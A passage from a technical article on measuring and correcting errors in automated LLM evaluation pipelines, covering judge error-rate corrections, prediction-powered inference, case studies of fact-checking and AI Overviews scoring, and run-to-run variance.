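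Repairing the extractor's error takes a second correction. Let u be the share of true assertions that the extractor keeps, v the share of false ones it keeps, and d the share of kept true assertions that it distorts. If t is the true share in the text, then

p = u(1 − d)t / [ut + v(1 − t)], which gives t = v·p / [u(1 − d) − (u − v)p]

With u = 0.9, v = 0.7 and d = 0.05, the gap between the texts returns to its full size:

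| | Text A | Text B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 79.7% | 85.6% | 5.9 |
| Corrected for the verifier | 79.5% | 87.4% | 7.9 |
| Corrected for both steps | 80.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |

The second correction is rarely practical, because people must read whole texts and list every assertion, including those the extractor missed.

Correcting a score can make it less accurate if the error rates were measured on claims unlike the ones being scored. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of true claims written by people, but only 88% of true claims from the extractor, because some of those lack context. The reported score for text A falls to 74.1%. Correcting it with the 95% rate gives 72.1%, which is further from the true 79.5% than the uncorrected score. Correcting it with the 88% rate gives 79.5%.

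The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for this, based on the variance

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of claims scored, m₀ the number of labelled false claims and m₁ the number of labelled true ones. Suppose A and B are now large collections of texts, so that the first term vanishes, and people have labelled 100 claims of each kind. The corrected score for A is then uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The gap between A and B is uncertain by only about 1 point, because both scores use the same error rates and most of the uncertainty cancels. This makes it tempting to label claims once and use the error rates for every system.

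The same labels might be better used to estimate the score directly, by averaging them. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, Lee and colleagues' results imply that both must be at least 85% for the corrected score to have a lower variance than that average, even with unlimited automatic scoring. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, none of seven judges met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini met it.

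### A few human labels and many automatic scores

*Prediction-powered inference* combines both kinds of data without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In its adjustable form, the estimate is

ȳ + λ(q_all − q_lab)

where ȳ is the average human label in the labelled sample, q_lab is the pipeline's average score on that sample, and q_all is its average on a much larger unlabelled set. Suppose people pass 76% of 200 labelled answers. The pipeline passes 82% of the same answers but only 80% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly too easy. With λ = 1 the estimate is 76 + (80 − 82) = 74%. With λ = 0 it is the human average of 76%. Evaluators choose λ to minimize the variance, so a useless scorer gets a weight near zero.

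This method has an advantage for two-step pipelines. If the human labels are final verdicts, it corrects for the generator and the scorer together.

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) derived a limit on the saving in labels for pass/fail scores. If ρ is the correlation between the automatic and human verdicts, the best unbiased estimator still needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as a plain average. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

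The limit arises because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the tested model. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. If the judge rejects 5 right answers and accepts 5 wrong ones, ρ² is 0.20, and 160 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 200 without it. If all 10 mistakes are rejections of right answers, ρ² is 0.44, and 111 labels are enough. The agreement rate alone doesn't show how many labels a judge saves. A judge that passed 90% of these answers at random would agree with people 82% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

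Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings on two benchmarks and found that pass/fail judges could save more than half of the labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Their proof applies to any automatic pass/fail score, so it also covers two-step pipelines. But its limit on savings doesn't apply if checking is much easier than answering. A verifier that has the source article may well be right more often than a model that wrote from memory.

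Another approach is to set bounds on the judge's error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the failure rate and the judge's error rates that together make all the observed labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within the bounds. In principle the bounds could come from earlier experience with the judge, but in their experiments they came from human labels, as ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true rate.

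The bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the data into groups. Setting separate bounds for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. However, the bounds can introduce bias. An analysis of the simplest case, where the error rates are fixed at single values, shows that wrong values distort the estimate however much data there is. If 5% of answers are failures, a mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate distorts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal mistake in the assumed detection rate.

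### Tracing errors through real pipelines

In *CoCoReviewBench*, accuracy against the PhD students' labels varied widely between steps. Grouping reviewers' comments on the same point was 93.4% accurate, and settling disputes between reviewers was 81.4% accurate. Settling disputes between reviewers and authors was the least accurate step, at 66.8%, an average of 79.8% for accepted papers and 50.0% for rejected ones. The pipeline settles disputes by consulting the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary, which often gives no detailed reason on the disputed point. If 70% of the review text came from rejected papers, the reviewer-author step would be about 59% accurate.

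Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, traced evidence through a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model. A search selects up to eight passages, a judge gives a verdict, and a set of rules can replace that verdict with "not enough information". They tested 293 claims from three datasets, first with small collections that serve as an oracle for the search because they contain only the evidence human annotators had used, and then with full collections of Wikipedia or web pages.

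With the small collections, the judge received complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The fact-checker still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide in 15 of those cases, and the rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. One rule, meant for claims about what someone said, misfired on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb. On 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, a loss that a better search could not have recovered.

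The full collections exposed a different weakness. These are the results for 100 claims from FEVER, a Wikipedia-based dataset:

| | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Complete evidence reached the judge, of 66 | 65 | 54 |
| Correct on supported or refuted claims, of 66 | 57 | 56 |
| Correct on "not enough information" claims, of 34 | 24 | 6 |

Overall accuracy fell by 19 points, and 18 of the 19 lost verdicts were on claims that the evidence cannot settle. The search also found less of the evidence, but that was not the main cause of the drop. The small collection often held nothing on the subject of such a claim, so the judge could easily abstain. The full collection supplied related passages, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict. Labels on ideal evidence would not have revealed this problem. The researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so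 the exact rates may differ on new ones.

The third study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), collected the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. It used Grok 4.1 Fast to extract 98,020 claims from these answers and check them against the pages the answers cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported.

Two annotators checked the extraction on 100 answers. Of 1,379 claims, only 24 were faulty, half of them because they did not make sense on their own. None contained information that was not in the answer, so there was no sign that the extractor had silently corrected errors. But it had missed 273 facts, about one in six. If missed facts were unsupported twice as often as extracted ones, the overall unsupported rate would be 12.8% instead of 11.0%.

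To check the verifier, the annotators reviewed 20 claims for each of its five verdicts and agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts. This agreement rate measures how often a given verdict is right (its *predictive value*). It does not measure sensitivity or specificity, so it can't be used in the correction formula.

The difference matters because the verifier marked 84.6% of all claims "clear", meaning directly supported, and the annotators disagreed with one of the 20 "clear" claims they checked. That claim represents about 4% of the dataset. If it was only vaguely supported, the 11.0% rate of unsupported claims hardly changes, but if it was unsupported, the true rate is about 15%. The verifier would then be missing more than a quarter of unsupported claims, even though the annotators agreed with every rejection they reviewed. The best use of further labels would be to check more "clear" verdicts.

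Some errors came from neither step. For weather questions, the crawler often saved the cited pages hours or days after Google had written the answer, and the forecasts had changed by then. The verifier correctly found that the saved page did not support the claim, and the annotators would have agreed because they worked from the same saved pages. Only a final verdict based on the page as it was when Google wrote the answer could have exposed the mistake.

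### Rerunning the generator

An interval around a score should cover every source of random variation in that score. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, asks evaluators to state whether their interval covers the choice of labelled examples, the choice of test items, repeated runs of the judge, or some combination. A two-step evaluation has another source of variation, the generator, which might have written different claims or a different rubric.

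A judge's verdicts can vary even when its settings should make them repeatable. Pavlíček and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero and fixed the random seed. When they reran the test with the small collections, all 293 requests to the judge were identical to those in the first run, yet 20 verdicts changed. With the full collections, 32 verdicts changed, and accuracy on the three datasets moved by +4.0, −5.4 and +2.0 points. The judge had the same passages both times, so these changes reflect only its own noise.

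To measure how much of the variance in scores comes from the generator, an evaluator can generate several artifacts and score each one several times. Suppose a pipeline writes five sets of claims for the same test and scores each set four times. The scores within a set have an average variance of 4, and the averages of the five sets have a variance of 10. Scorer noise accounts for 4/4 = 1 of that 10, because each average is taken over four scores. The generator's variance is therefore about 9, and the score from a single run has a standard deviation of √(9 + 4) = 3.6 points. Rescoring only one set of claims would give an estimate of 2, because it leaves out the generator's variance.

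If two systems each have one run and their errors are independent, a 7-point difference between them exceeds the 95% margin of 5.5 points estimated from rescoring, but not the true margin of 10 points. The rescoring estimate would therefore make the difference look statistically significant when it is not.

If both systems share a rubric, part of the rubric's error cancels in the comparison. The evaluator should then generate several rubrics, score both systems with each, and see how much the gap between their scores varies. A benchmark with one permanent rubric gives repeatable scores without this step, but its result might not hold for another equally good rubric.

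Human labels on individual claims apply to one run of the extractor, and a new run may produce claims that nobody has checked. Labels on the final verdict remain valid after a rerun because they concern the tested text. Because the claims from one text come from a single run, an evaluator who estimates uncertainty by resampling should resample whole texts, not separate claims.

### Validation on one system may not apply to another

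Fiedler tested what happens when evaluators reuse error rates. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
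| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so it magnifies any gap caused by the judge grading the two models differently. If the quantity is 0.25, a false gap of 3 points becomes 12.

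No method gave a trustworthy answer with a judge this poor. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval of 6 to 24 points just missed the true value.

In the mathematics result, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction produced a clear lead for Qwen where there was almost none. A test for different error rates can therefore rule out sharing them but can't prove that sharing is safe, especially when two systems are nearly tied.

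Some measures don't carry over from one text to another, even if the scorer behaves identically. Of the claims that the verifier accepts from text A, 95% are true. If only half of the extracted claims were true, that figure would fall to 83%. The average correction changes too. Adding 0.3 points to text A's reported score gives the true 80%, but the same adjustment would leave text B at 85.9% instead of 90%. A high agreement rate does little to prevent such errors. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of every system's answers can still overrate one system by 10 points and underrate another by 10.

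In a two-step pipeline, the extractor's error rates also depend on which system wrote the text. In Wanner and colleagues' comparison, the parser-based extractor made far more mistakes on GPT-4's sentences than on Alpaca's. A new version of a tested system can therefore need new labels even if the pipeline is unchanged. If the new version makes fewer but subtler mistakes, a specificity measured on the old version will probably be too high for the new one.
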